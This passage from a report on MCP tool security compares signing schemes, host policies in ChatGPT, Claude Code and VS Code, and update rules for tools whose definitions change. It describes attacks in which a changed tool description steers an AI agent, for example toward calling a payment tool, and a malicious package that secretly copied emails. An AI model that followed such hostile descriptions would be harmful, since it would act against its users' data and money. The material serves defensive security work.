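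Signatures also help before a tool is first approved. A host that knew Postmark's public key could have detected that someone else had published `postmark-mcp`. The host needs a trustworthy source for these keys. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a registry that stores them along with signed definitions and a log of changes.

A signature identifies the author of an update, but a dishonest provider can sign a hostile one. In the wallpaper example, the provider changes only the program behind the tool, so the old signature remains valid. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the description of the web API behind the tool. This would reveal a change to the API, but the provider computes the hash, and a program can start copying documents without changing its API.

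ETDI can limit the damage through permissions. Each tool gets an access token that covers only what the user approved, so `search` might be able to read invoices but not delete them. This works for services that check the token, but it wouldn't stop a program on the user's own computer from reading local files.

Bhatt and colleagues have built a prototype, but they base their case for ETDI on its design rather than on tests with users or real attacks. They acknowledge that providers would have to manage keys, that both providers and hosts would have to adopt the system, and that repeated approvals could annoy users.

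### What hosts do when a tool changes

ChatGPT has the strictest documented policy among the major hosts considered here. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that, once an administrator approves a server for a company's workspace, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and their inputs. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. New tools are off by default, and the administrator sees a comparison of the old and new versions of any existing tool that has changed.

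The snapshot freezes the definition, but the server can still change. If the provider adds an optional argument, calls from the old definition may still work. An incompatible change can make those calls fail until the administrator refreshes the list, and ChatGPT doesn't notify the administrator that a review is due. A reply to Shay-NoodleSeed in *MCP App updates / notification*, on OpenAI's developer forum, calls this a known limitation.

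The same approach applies to plugins that OpenAI has reviewed for public use. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez reports slightly changing one tool description and then reinstalling the plugin, which didn't bring the new text into ChatGPT. Freezing descriptions to block hostile changes also blocks corrections.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code automatically fetches the new list of tools when a server announces a change, and keeps the old list if that request fails. Users have to approve a server from a project's shared configuration file before Claude Code first connects to it, but that approval covers the server rather than a particular version of its tools.

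In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, trusting a project can be enough to let its MCP servers start without a separate prompt, according to VS Code's security guide. The setup instructions give this example of a launch command:

```text
npx -y @playwright/mcp@latest
```

The word `latest` selects the newest release, so the program can change while the command stays the same. A check of the launch command, like the one that Charikov and colleagues tested in Cursor, would not detect the change. To pin the program as well, the user would have to replace `latest` with an exact version number.

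### How often the host would have to ask

Since a hash flags every edit, most approval prompts may be for harmless changes. Users may then stop reading the prompts, and approval would no longer protect them. No published study appears to have measured how often people read a prompt about a changed MCP tool, or how often they approve a harmful change.

Bharti's registry data allow a rough estimate of the number of prompts. In the last 30 days of his study, an average of 38.7 server descriptions changed per day, or about 2 per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a person with ten servers would see a change about every seven weeks, and a company with 500 would see one a day. If the hash covered the whole registry entry, the company would see about seven a day. A host would instead hash the tool definitions, which usually contain far more text, so the real number could well be higher.

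Very few of these changes are likely to be attacks. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none, although his scanner could have missed disguised ones. If one change in 10,000 were hostile, a reviewer who saw one change a day would wait 27 years, on average, for the first attack, and would have to be paying attention that day to catch it.

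Hosts can make changes easier to review by showing only the differences and sorting them. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies software that sits between agents and servers, compares schemas with a saved baseline, and grades each change by severity. trackr.live's *Detecting MCP Rug Pulls When an Approved Tool Rewrites Its Own Description* recommends sending a change to an ordinary review queue if the server's version number has also changed, and to the security team otherwise. This would reduce urgent alerts, but an attacker can raise the version number too, as the publisher of `postmark-mcp` did.

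### Strict pinning, automatic updates and rules by risk

Strict pinning blocks useful changes along with harmful ones. A company that had pinned GitHub's `create_repository` before June 2026 would have delayed the change to making repositories private by default, which is safer. Exact pinning also stopped the harmless calls in Kim and Kang's comparison. If the tool runs on a remote server, the company can only stop using it or accept the new handler.

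Automatic updates deliver malicious releases as quickly as fixes. Delaying package updates is a possible compromise. GitHub (2026) reports that VS Code now waits two hours before it installs a new version of an extension. Two hours wouldn't have helped against `postmark-mcp`, whose warning record appeared nine days after the malicious release. A two-week delay would have, but it would also hold back urgent security fixes. A delay also protects users only if someone examines the new version in the meantime.

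Another compromise is to set the rule by what the tool can do. The invoice company's customers might treat `search` and a payment tool like this:

| What changed | `search` | `pay_invoice` |
|---|---|---|
| The description | Follow it and record the difference | Ask again and show the difference |
| A new optional argument | Follow it, unless it asks for private data | Ask again |
| The label that says whether the tool only reads | Ask again | Ask again |
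| The server's host | Ask again | Block until someone has checked the move |

Kraishan also recommends a new approval when a server moves to a different host. The rest of the table builds on the distinction between read-only tools and those that write or delete, which some hosts already make for individual calls. Claude's settings list the two kinds separately, according to Wheelhouse's *Refreshing your Claude connector to get new tools*, and users can choose for each tool whether Claude needs permission. To support such distinctions, Anthropic requires every tool in its connector directory to be labeled as read-only or destructive.

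The provider writes that label, however, so a host should record its own classification when the user approves the tool. Read-only tools also carry risks. `search` changes nothing on the server, but the provider receives whatever the model puts in `query`. A new description could also lead the model to use `pay_invoice`. Automatic updates are therefore safest for read-only tools in conversations that contain no private data and offer no powerful tools. Labels for trust and sensitive data could help hosts recognise such conversations, but the proposals for them were still drafts in March 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

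For the most dangerous tools, a host can ask for approval before every call, even if the definition hasn't changed. Anthropic offers a version of this for government customers. If an administrator switches on a tool in Claude Desktop, users have to approve each use and can't give lasting permission. A person who sees the recipient and the amount can stop a payment that results from a hostile tool description. The same prompt would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because the user would have seen an ordinary email to the right person, and the server added the hidden copy after the call was approved.
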